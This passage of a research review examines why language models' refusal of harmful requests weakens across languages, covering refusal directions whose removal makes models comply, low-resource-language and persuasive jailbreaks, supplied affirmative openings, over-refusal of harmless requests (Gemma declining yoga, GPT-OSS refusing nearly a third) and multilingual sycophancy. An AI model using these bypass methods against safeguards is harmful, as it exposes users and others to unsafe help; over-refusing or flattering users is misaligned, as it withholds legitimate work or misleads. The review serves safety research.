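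They did this for 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they added the direction to the models' activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and many of their answers were unsafe. Both tests changed the activations but not the requests, so the direction must help cause refusal.

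However, the calculation compares harmful requests with harmless ones. In an assistant that refuses nearly everything harmful, comparing refused requests with answered ones would give almost the same arrow, so the arrow could reflect recognition of harm, a decision to refuse, or both. "Recognition" here means only that the activations differ between harmful and harmless requests.

### Recognising harm and refusing

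Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by taking activations from different tokens. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped requests by whether they were harmful, while those at the template tokens after it grouped requests by whether the model would refuse. A harmful request that the model went on to answer could therefore group with the harmful requests at the first position and with the harmless ones at the second. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the first position gives a separate harmfulness direction.

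To check that the two directions do different things, the team took harmless instructions and added a question asking whether they could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No".

The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than promote refusing words, since promoting them would be unlikely to make a model write "Certainly". The second result is weaker evidence. The team takes it to mean that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm, but a direction that only promoted negative words would also produce "No". In this test, an affirmative opening signals that the model recognises harm, because of the question it answers.

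The separation also appears in newer models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

However, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the last token of the instruction explained measurements along the harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 runs. This especially complicates comparisons between languages, because requests in Japanese or Hindi usually end with a verb, while English ones often end with a noun. An apparent difference in recognising harm could therefore be partly a difference in word order.

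### One direction in many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a refusal direction computed in one language works in others. They machine-translated English requests into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. They tested chat models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families.

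Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in all the languages the models normally refused in. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect in the three models tested, with compliance near or above 90%. Adding the English direction in Gemma-2-9B cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

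Two choices in the method make this universality easier to find. For each language, the team discarded harmful requests to which the model was unlikely to open with a refusal. They then chose the direction whose removal most reduced the log-odds of a refusing first token:

refusal score = ln P(refusing first token) − ln P(any other first token)

This score is similar to the refusal-affirmation gap but compares refusing tokens with all others. To calculate it, the team compiled a list of typical refusing first tokens for each language. The chosen direction therefore strongly affects the opening. The experiment shows that when a model refuses, much the same direction produces the refusal in each language, though harmful requests may not activate that direction equally well in every language.

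Wang, Wang and colleagues found that they probably don't. They used a silhouette score to measure how well harmful and harmless requests separate at the layer where they had extracted the direction. If a is a request's average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from the other group, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. An average score near 1 means the groups are clearly separate, and one near 0 means they overlap.

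| Model | English | German | Thai | Yoruba | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Harmful and harmless requests were best separated in English in all three models, but the separation score is a poor guide to safety in the other languages. In Llama, Yoruba scored higher than German, although the model complied with harmful requests far more often in Yoruba. The team suggests that the harmful Yoruba requests formed a compact group that was still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

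Their other evidence is more convincing. The activations for harmful requests that the models answered lay between those for refused requests and those for harmless ones. When the team shifted these activations towards those for refused requests, the models refused nearly all of the requests they had answered. This suggests that the models could still refuse in those languages, but that these requests had not activated refusal strongly enough.

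### Weak links in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to contradict this universality. The study covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and then wrote versions adapted to local culture.

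The team computed a harmful-minus-harmless arrow in each language and measured how much of the English arrow each of the others reproduced. This "retained component" is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, times the target-language arrow's length divided by the English arrow's length. It is 100% if the arrows are identical and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. The table gives the percentages at layer 16 for the literal translations.

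| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeded 10%, with a cosine of 0.46 and an arrow about 59% as long as the English one. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar figures, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main reason for the weak link.

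The 2025 study included none of these four languages. Its closest equivalent was Yoruba, which was also the exception. The methods also differed. Wang, Wang and colleagues chose the layer where the direction had the greatest effect, kept only requests that the model was inclined to refuse, and tested the direction by intervening. Oppong and colleagues compared arrows without intervening, and describe their evidence as correlational. The two results are compatible if languages share a refusal direction but harmful requests in some languages barely activate it.

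Poor comprehension could also produce a weak link, because a model that hasn't understood a request is unlikely to recognise it as harmful. Native speakers judged that the models understood these languages poorly in many cases. The tokenisers also split Amharic into many fragments, and some Amharic answers contained corrupted script. But poor comprehension of the language doesn't explain one published case, in which Mistral complied with a harmful Swahili request in fluent, grammatical Swahili.

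The study also measured refusal more directly, using the average probability that a response would open with any standard refusal phrase in English or the target language. This was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for adapted ones. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models fail to start a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. This overstates the result, because a refusal worded differently or written in an unexpected language would count as a failure to refuse. The models also often repeated the prompt or produced garbled text, so a low probability of refusal doesn't imply a high probability of "Sure".

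### Shared pathways for writing a refusal

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons instead of a single direction. They looked for links between neurons in neighbouring layers, in English and nine other languages. A link counted as part of a safety pathway if the two neurons were active together especially often on harmful material, or if changing one strongly affected the other. They then identified the pathways that each of the other languages shared with English.

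Answers tended to be safer in languages that shared more pathways with English. To test whether these shared pathways affected safety, the team suppressed them and, as a control, an equal number of random pathways. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers in languages other than English on AdvBench-x, a multilingual version of AdvBench.

| Model | Unchanged | Random pathways suppressed | Shared pathways suppressed |
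|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4 | 31.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 32.3 | 91.7 |

The random control makes this strong evidence that safety in other languages depends partly on pathways shared with English. But the effects aren't simply additive. Suppressing all of a language's safety pathways in Qwen3-8B gave a lower unsafe rate, 82.7%, than suppressing only the shared ones.

Miao and colleagues argue that models understand harmful requests in these languages but fail to route them to refusal. The pathways they found are not enough to show this, because the team identified them using harmful requests already paired with refusals and averaged the neurons' activity over the response tokens. The pathways may therefore reflect how a model writes a refusal once it has started one, more than how it recognises harm beforehand.

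A training experiment gives better support. The team trained Gemma-2-9B on safety examples in several languages but left out the language they planned to test. Across five languages tested this way, the average rate of unsafe answers on AdvBench-x fell from 3.7% to 0.7%. Since the model had no new safety examples in the tested language, it must already have represented much of what it needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

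### Where the process fails

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tried to measure recognition and refusal separately in 18 languages. They wrote a harmless counterpart of the same structure and length for each of 385 harmful prompts, and translated both. For each language, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They report AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

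In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the AUC was at least 0.85 from early layers onward, yet the models often failed to refuse harmful requests. Information about harm was present but apparently did not activate refusal strongly enough. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to 0.5 in the late layers, which suggests that recognition of harm had failed or weakened.

The boundary between these two failures is not entirely clear. When Ifebi and colleagues classified failures layer by layer, most were mixed, with weakened signals for both harm and refusal. They took the activations from the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly information about refusal. Each prompt also differed from its counterpart in a few words, so a classifier could succeed by detecting those words even if the model did not represent the request as dangerous.

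*Minionese* also reports that the activation directions that distinguish harmful prompts in other languages are 40 to 65 degrees from the English direction, even for languages with plenty of training text. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found much closer agreement in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and Indian languages. The cosine between the English harm direction and those for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam averaged 0.90 (about 26 degrees) in the middle of the network. Different methods may explain part of the gap between the two results. Kompella and Mahajan subtracted average activations, while Ifebi and colleagues, in *Minionese*, compared the weights of separately trained classifiers, which can differ a great deal even when the classifiers use similar information.

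Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model's lower safety in the Indian languages is not a failure to detect harm. Their results fit a narrower conclusion, that the model detects the harm but the signal is often too weak to produce a refusal. The harm arrows in those languages were only 59% to 67% as long as the English one. The team also took harmful requests in those languages that the model had answered and strengthened the harm direction at every step of generation. The model then refused 65% of them, compared with about 13% when the team added a random direction of the same size. Only 4% of harmless requests became refusals.

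Most of these findings therefore concern different stages and don't conflict. A shared direction can produce refusal in many languages, but the signal that should activate it is weaker in some and nearly absent in a few. The Swahili results do conflict. Oppong and colleagues found Swahili unusually well linked to English in Llama, while Ifebi and colleagues found almost no separation between harmful and harmless Swahili prompts along the main English refusal direction in any of their models, including Llama. The two teams used different prompts and computed their directions differently. Testing both methods on the same prompts could show which difference matters.

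### After the opening is in place

A supplied opening does not change the model's internal representation of the request, and *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested whether that representation marked the request as harmful. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a classifier gave an average harm score of 0.98 to harmful requests that the model complied with after an affirmative opening, compared with 0.97 for requests it refused without an opening and 0.06 for harmless requests. The model therefore gave unsafe answers mostly to requests that it had represented as harmful.

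With a milder opening that didn't commit the model to helping, the model still refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The harm score now partly predicted which requests it refused. When a refused request was paired with an answered one, the refused request had the higher score in 63% to 72% of pairs, depending on the layer. The sample is small, but it suggests that the outcome depends on both how strongly the model recognizes harm and how strongly the opening pushes it to comply.

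Refusal is harder to track after the opening, because the measurement evidently depends on which words are present. The activation along the harm direction at the start of the answer was 2.80 without an opening and 0.22 after the affirmative one, but a harmless phrase introducing a fun fact lowered it further, to −0.82. The drop after the affirmative opening therefore can't show by itself that agreement suppresses refusal.

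Changing the model's activations directly gave clearer results. The experimenter computed the difference between the activations early in a normal refusal and those early in an answer with the supplied opening. Adding this difference back early in the answer restored refusal for 74% of harmful requests that hadn't been used to compute it, even though the opening stayed in place. A random change of the same size restored none. An affirmative first word therefore changes the model's internal state without making refusal impossible, and reversing much of that change usually restores refusal.

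A model that misses the harm in a request can still recognize it while answering. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied requests reworded to get past safety training, with no supplied openings. One rewording method made the request register as harmless, but the model's activations showed strong signals of both harm and refusal as it wrote the unsafe answer. The team measured each signal at the token where it peaked, so the signals may have been weaker at other tokens. They suggest that the signals came too late to change the response.

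When a model fails to recognise that a request is harmful, as may often happen in Yoruba and Zulu, an opening "Sure" is mainly a symptom of that failure. The opening is a cause of the unsafe answer when the model has recognised the harm and would have refused, but complies after someone supplies "Sure", as in the English experiments.

Hindi and Turkish seem to fall in between. Activating refusal too weakly may lead a model that detects the harm to produce an affirmative opening, which may then make it less likely to recover and refuse. But the model might also have complied after a neutral opening, so detecting the harm doesn't prove that the opening contributed to the unsafe answer.

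If the result with the milder opening holds in other languages, a weaker harm signal should also make a supplied opening more effective. No published study seems to have tested this by measuring harm recognition in several languages and then supplying equivalent openings. Such a test would need to account for any reasoning the model writes before its answer. When Sarvam-30B answered requests in Indian languages, 90% to 95% of the characters in its reasoning were basic Latin, and it appeared to deliberate in English. The first words it wrote were therefore usually in a different language from the opening the user saw.

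## Comparisons between languages

Some current models give more unsafe answers in some other languages than in English, others are about equally safe in English and in translation, and a few are less safe in English. Measurements inside models suggest that harmful requests activate refusal less strongly in some languages than in English, so one would expect the first pattern in those languages.

### Unsafe answers in current models

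Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) made the widest recent comparison, covering 60 languages, in *How I Aligned Your Model*. For MSafeTemp, their collection of training and test prompts, they took 200 direct harmful requests from HarmBench, an English benchmark, and 500 test requests, often more elaborate, from WildGuardMix. They removed the words that made each request harmful, translated the remaining template, and filled its gaps with harmful terms in the new language. The HarmBench prompts cover all 60 languages and the WildGuardMix prompts cover 44.

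Each model always output its most likely next token, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers judged unsafe, averaged over languages in the "translated" columns. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that each model refused. The team made these requests by filling the HarmBench templates with harmless terms.

| Model | HarmBench, English originals | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English originals | WildGuardMix, translated | Harmless requests refused |
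|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 5.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 25.1 |

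Olmo gave no unsafe answers to the English HarmBench requests but answered 13.7% of the translated requests unsafely. Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. Gemma's rate fell with translation on HarmBench but rose on WildGuardMix.

Qwen's rate of unsafe answers stayed at or below 0.5% throughout. GPT-OSS's rate did too, but the model also refused almost a third of the requests labelled harmless, so its low rate may partly come from refusing anything that resembles a harmful request. The share of truly harmless requests it refused is probably lower, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

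These comparisons change the harmful terms in the prompts as well as the language, and the choice of terms matters. With only one set of terms per template, the team would have missed about half of the templates that led to unsafe answers. They also refilled the templates in English, which gives a better baseline for isolating the effect of language than the original prompts. Still, the new terms can't have made the prompts harder for both models to refuse, or easier for both, because much the same prompts raised Olmo's unsafe rate and lowered Llama's.

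As with the invented languages B and C, these overall rates can't show whether openings play any part in the differences.

The average difference in safety scores is small among languages with plenty of training text. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models with 670 harmful prompts in each of English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A judge model scored each answer from 0 for full compliance to 1 for a refusal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 in every language because filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. For the other 12 models, the average score across all four languages was 0.03 lower than the English score, so the average across the three non-English languages was about 0.04 lower.

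Individual models varied much more. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and about 0.49 in the other three languages. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.45 in English and about 0.49 in the others, so it was slightly safer outside English.

### Answers that miss the point

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text in a model's training data. But a low rate of unsafe answers in such a language can be misleading, because a model that doesn't understand a request can neither refuse it properly nor help with it.

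Akinode and colleagues put harmful requests to 16 models in English and in African languages, and GPT-4.1 labelled each answer as unsafe, refused or off-target. An off-target answer neither refuses nor gives the harmful help, usually because the model seems not to have understood the request.

Averaged over the models, the unsafe rate rose only slightly, from 15.8% in English to 17.2% in six African languages, while refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7% and off-target answers rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an extreme case. It refused 56.3% of the requests in English and only 17.8% in the African languages, yet its unsafe rate was slightly lower in the African languages (38.1%) than in English (39.9%). Off-target answers also rose when the requests were harmless. GPT-4o gave them to 13% of harmless prompts in English and 39% in Amharic, so caution about harm can't be the main reason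 for them.

The change in the unsafe rate is also small because the figure pools different kinds of request. The study gives results by language for nine models. On 100 requests that translators rendered faithfully, their average unsafe rate was 5.8% in English and 15.3% in the African languages. On 343 requests written for African settings, it was 22.5% in English and 20.2% in the African languages. Before this second set was translated, the team discarded prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused. This filter may have raised the English rate more than the others, so the faithful translations give a fairer comparison.

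The content of a request can affect the unsafe rate as much as its language does. When native speakers adapted the 100 translated requests to African settings, the nine models' average unsafe rate in English rose from 5.8% to 17.0%. In MSafeTemp, by contrast, replacing generic harmful terms with local ones lowered the unsafe rate for most models.

Native speakers also labelled answers from five of the models to the same 50 prompts in each of six languages. The first three columns of the table give their majority labels as percentages of all answers. The last column gives the percentage of answers labelled unsafe, excluding off-target answers.

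| Language | Refused | Unsafe | Off-target | Unsafe share of on-target answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 32 |
| Hausa | 42.8 | 47.6 | 9.6 | 53 |
| Chichewa | 36.4 | 41.6 | 22.0 | 53 |
| Yoruba | 26.8 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 56 |
| Igbo | 26.8 | 22.0 | 51.2 | 45 |
| Amharic | 15.2 | 21.6 | 63.2 | 59 |

Amharic has the lowest unsafe rate of the six languages, even though the models refused least often in Amharic and, when they did address the request, gave harmful help more often than in any other language.

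Using the last column to predict how a model with better comprehension would behave means assuming that the off-target answers would have split between refusal and help in the same proportions as the other answers. This assumption may be wrong. When the team mixed English into the African-language prompts, off-target answers became rarer, and the average unsafe rate fell by about 1 to 8 points in each of six models. Better understanding seems to have led mostly to refusals there, although the English words themselves may have made refusal more likely.

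Studies of openings also need to count off-target answers separately, because these answers can begin with "Yes" or "Sure". Counting them as safe would make affirmative openings look less dangerous in languages the model understands poorly.

### Fixing the language of the first words

None of these benchmarks controls how an answer begins. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the language of the first words of the model's reasoning rather than of its final answer. They translated 2,000 toxic prompts from English into seven languages and gave them to four open reasoning models. The reasoning began with the English word "Okay" in one condition and with a word or phrase in the language of the prompt in the other. They did this to control the language of the whole chain of reasoning, since models often reason in English whatever the language of the prompt.

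The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers over the four models, with a rough translation of the words that the team used.

| Language of the prompt | Meaning of the words in that language | Reasoning starts with "Okay" | Reasoning starts in the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | "okay" or "good" | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Spanish | "first" | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| Japanese | "first" | 9.9 | 9.5 |
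| Chinese | "hmm" in three models, "first" in one | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Korean | "first" in two models, "good" in two | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Swahili | mostly the start of a phrase such as "in order to" | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Telugu | "to begin" | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Only Russian showed a large difference. The rate of unsafe answers was 4.6 points higher when the reasoning began in Russian. In the other six languages, the two conditions were within one point of each other.

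In their text, Tam and colleagues describe a stronger pattern than the averages show. They write that starting with "Okay" raised the unsafe rate of two models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B, by 1 to 3.5 points for Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Spanish. Averaged across all four models, the unsafe rate with "Okay" is at most 0.8 points higher for the first three languages and is lower for Spanish. These results can both be true only if the other two models offset the effect. For Spanish, "Okay" would have to have lowered their unsafe rate by at least 3 points on average. The effect would then depend more on the model than on the language, but the paper has no table of safety results by model to check this.

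The openings differ in meaning as well as in language. The team chose them from how the models had begun their reasoning on mathematics problems, and the usual words were not translations of each other. Replacing "Okay" with the Spanish or Japanese word for "first" changes the language and also removes a word that can express agreement. If agreement and reasoning in Spanish each made unsafe answers more likely, removing one while adding the other could leave a difference near zero.

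Russian is the only language in which every model received a word close in meaning to "Okay", so its results come closest to isolating the effect of language. But one language can't establish a pattern, and in Korean, where two of the models received a word for "good", the average shifted slightly in the opposite direction. The first word also set the language of the reasoning that followed, so the Russian difference could have arisen at any point in that reasoning. The safety test had no condition without a fixed opening, so it can't show whether "Okay" or its Russian counterpart made the models less safe than usual.

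Without a fixed opening, Qwen3-30B usually began its reasoning the same way within each language on a set of about 500 mathematics problems per language. It began with the Russian word for "okay" 490 times when the problem was in Russian, and with the English "Okay" between 490 and 499 times for Spanish, Japanese, Korean, Swahili and Telugu problems. The fixed Russian opening was therefore the one that the model would normally have written, while the Spanish word for "first" had appeared only five times. Differences between languages in such an experiment could partly reflect how natural each opening was for the model. However, these problems were harmless, and the model might begin differently on harmful requests.

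The low unsafe rates in Swahili and Telugu probably don't mean that the four models were safer in those languages. Even when reasoning in English, they solved only 57% of the mathematics problems in Swahili and 70% in Telugu, compared with 88% in Chinese. Some of their answers to toxic prompts were probably off-target, and the study did not count these separately.

### Telling the model to answer in English

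An instruction can change the language of the whole answer, including its opening. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with harmful requests that GPT-5.1 had reworded to be persuasive, for example by citing an authority. The average rate of unsafe answers was 72% in Hindi, 66% to 67% in English, Marathi and Bengali, and 59% in Punjabi. These rates are far higher than those in MSafeTemp, partly because the rewording was designed to get past safety training.

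In one experiment, the team took Punjabi prompts about illegal activity and added an instruction to always answer in English. The share of unsafe answers rose from 68.9% to 82.2%, an increase of 24 answers out of 180. There were 30 prompts for each of six persuasive techniques, and the unsafe rate rose for all six.

Besides changing the opening, the instruction lengthened the prompt and put the whole answer in English. Models may write fuller and more coherent answers in English, which a judge would be more likely to score as harmful. Mondal and colleagues suggest that weak command of Punjabi partly explains why the rate was lower without the instruction. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that an English "Sure" is more powerful than a Punjabi one.

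Weak command of a language can't explain every low rate of unsafe answers. Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat, a model built mainly for Hindi and English, gave unsafe answers to 68% of the Hindi prompts and 23% of the Punjabi ones. It was trained on less Punjabi text than Hindi text, yet it explicitly refused 55% of the Punjabi prompts and only 15% of the Hindi ones.

Models don't always answer in the language of the prompt, which makes it harder to count affirmative openings. In one published example, a model answered a harmful Punjabi request in Telugu and began with the Telugu word for "certainly". A search for Punjabi openings would have missed it.

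### Agreement with users in 38 languages

Affirmative openings can also express agreement with what a user believes. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often six open models favoured agreeing with a user's opinion in 38 languages. The opinions ranged from diets to tax evasion. The models did not write anything. For each prompt, the team supplied one answer that agreed with the user and one that did not, and calculated a score for each:

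S(x, y) = (1/N) · Σ ln P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the supplied answer, and t₁ to t_N are the answer's tokens. The score is the average log-probability per token, and the model counts as agreeing if the agreeing answer scores higher. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model agreed.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages almost absent from assistant training |
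|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

Every model agreed more often in the five least-supported languages than in the high-resource ones. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a collapse of safety training. However, a model that couldn't tell the two answers apart would choose the agreeing one about half the time. A rise from 26% to 45% could therefore mean that the model had lost its preference for disagreeing, without gaining one for agreeing.

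Guessing doesn't fully explain the results, because several models agreed more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But agreement rose about as much on neutral topics (18.2 points for Qwen2.5) as on safety-critical ones (19.8 points). This looks more like a general weakness in those languages than a failure specific to safety.

Translation quality may also have contributed. The team used one translation system for 11 of the 14 low-resource languages and for none of the high-resource ones. However, two annotators checked the translations for each language.

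In the published examples, every agreeing answer begins with "Yes", while the other answers begin in various ways. The first word may account for some of the preference, but the team did not vary it separately. Its effect on the score also depends on how many tokens the answer contains. If "Yes" adds 2 to an answer's total log-probability, it raises the average by 0.1 when the answer has 20 tokens, but by only 0.025 when the model splits the same answer into 80 tokens, as can happen in some scripts. Rescoring the answers without their first word would show how much of the difference between languages depends on it.

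### Judges, length limits and word lists

A comparison between languages depends on how reliably the judge labels answers in each one. In the African-language study, GPT-4.1 gave the same label as the majority of native speakers for 80% of answers in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Two newer judges, from the Gemini and Claude families, agreed with the native speakers slightly more often overall, but both also did worst in Amharic. The native speakers did not label English answers, so it is unclear how much more reliable the judges would be in English.

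GPT-4.1 may have labelled too many answers as refusals. On a smaller set of prompts, native speakers labelled 35% of the five models' answers as refusals and 33% as unsafe. On the full set in the same six languages, GPT-4.1 labelled an average of 66% of those models' answers as refusals and 18% as unsafe. The difference in prompts could explain some of the gap, but Akinode and colleagues describe the smaller set as representative. If it is, the benchmark substantially understates the share of unsafe answers in African languages.

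In the Indian languages, the judge erred in the other direction. People and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rated 100 answers per language, and Gemini rated more of them unsafe in all four languages, by 4 percentage points in Punjabi and 8 in Bengali. These errors are larger than most of the differences Tam and colleagues found between openings. Comparing two openings on the same requests in the same language is more reliable than comparing languages, because some of the judge's errors should cancel out.

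In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared two judge models with human labels on 185 answers. Both models agreed with the human labels more often on whether an answer was a refusal than on whether it was unsafe. Refusal rates may therefore be easier to compare across languages than unsafe rates, but they can't replace them.

A judge model may give no verdict on the most dangerous material. Zhou and colleagues had a model check whether their partly translated prompts kept the original meaning. It returned no verdict for 117 of 2,205 harmful prompts, 105 of them from requests about chemical or biological topics. Because the team analysed only requests with a complete set of usable prompts, 14 of the 17 requests on those topics were excluded. If missing verdicts were more common in some languages, the languages would end up with different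 mixes of requests.

A prompt can also mix languages. The same team kept the frame of each request in English and translated either the words asking for help or the words describing the harmful act. Mistral Small 4's refusal rate differed by 13.7 points depending on which part was in Spanish, while GPT-5.4-mini's differed by under 2 points. Researchers who study mixed-language prompts therefore need to record which words they translated.

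A limit on answer length can also create differences between languages. The same number of tokens holds less text in scripts that need more tokens per word, so an answer may stop before it turns harmful, and a judge would then call it safe. When Zhou and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens, one model reached the limit in 10.0% of its answers, and this share varied by 6.8 percentage points between language combinations. With 4,096 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the limit in 0.8% of its answers.

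Searching for English refusal phrases is cheaper than using a judge, but it can fail completely in other languages. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in both English and Hindi. If it writes all its Hindi refusals in Hindi, a search for phrases such as "I cannot" finds none of them, and the measured unsafe rate for Hindi is 100% instead of 5%. If it writes 40% of those refusals in English, the measured rate is 62%.

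Translating the list of refusal phrases helps only if the model uses the translated phrases, so it is better to collect the refusals that the model writes in each language. The same applies to lists of affirmative openings.

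## Why an opening could have different effects in different languages and scripts

An affirmative opening could raise the chance of a harmful answer more in one language than in another, even if a model understood both equally well. The difference could come from what followed such words in the training text, how many tokens they take, their exact meaning, where "cannot" appears in a refusal, or whether the opening changes the language of the answer. Experiments directly support only the idea that one token can change the language of an answer, and they didn't measure safety. The other explanations are conjecture when applied to differences between languages, though some have good indirect support.

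Language also affects a model's response when there is no affirmative opening. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models harmful requests that each contained a web address, and recorded whether the model fetched the page. The page and the description of the fetching tool stayed in English. The models fetched the page for 46.9% of the English requests and for an average of 67.4% across six other languages. In four commercial models, the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, while the rate for harmless ones was about 95% in both, so the increase wasn't just a greater readiness to use tools. The result fits the finding that models' internal signals of harm are weaker in languages other than English. A study of openings has to separate their effect from this difference, which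 exists before any opening is added.

### What followed the word in training

Models learn what tends to follow a word, and edits to training data have made even "Chicken" work as the start of careful reasoning. English training text probably contains many helpful answers that begin with "Sure, here is" and many refusals that begin with "I'm sorry". If Telugu training text has few such answers, the Telugu word for "certainly" would be a weaker signal of what comes next.

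The mechanism has good experimental support in English, but its extension to other languages is conjecture, partly because nobody seems to have published a comparison of how common these openings are in each language's training text.

If this explanation is right, assent should make harmful help much more likely, and an apology should make it much less likely, in languages where both kinds of opening are common. In languages where both are rare, the answers that follow them should be more similar. The explanation only predicts how much the opening changes the answer, so a language's overall rate of unsafe answers could be high or low in either case.

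For many models, English is not the safest language, as it would be if safety depended only on having the most examples of refusal. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, in ten languages. English was the least safe language in 22 of them, including all 16 Grok configurations and all four from DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and an audit classified only 2.2% of its answers as failures to understand. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Every model family received the same requests, so the way a developer trains a model must matter as well as the language.

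If a translated "Sure" worked just as well in languages with almost no examples of assistants agreeing to requests, that would be strong evidence against this explanation. This could happen, because models share much of their internal machinery for refusal between languages and may also share what they have learned about assent. A direct test would repeat the word-swapping experiment in a second language. Researchers could replace the Hindi word for "yes" with an unrelated Hindi word throughout the training data, leave the English text unchanged, and see whether the unrelated word then led the model to help with harmful requests.

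### How many tokens the word takes

Computers store text as bytes, usually in the UTF-8 encoding, which uses one byte for a basic Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter, and three for most characters in Indian and East Asian scripts. A byte-based tokeniser, the kind most current models use, starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. It then repeatedly merges tokens that often occur together until its vocabulary is full. A word can't take more tokens than it has bytes, and a common word usually takes far fewer.

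| Word | Language | Bytes, the most tokens it could take |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | English | 3 |
| Да | Russian | 4 |
| نعم | Arabic | 6 |
| はい | Japanese | 6 |
| हाँ | Hindi | 9 |
| Certainly | English | 9 |
| ఖచ్చితంగా ("certainly") | Telugu | 27 |

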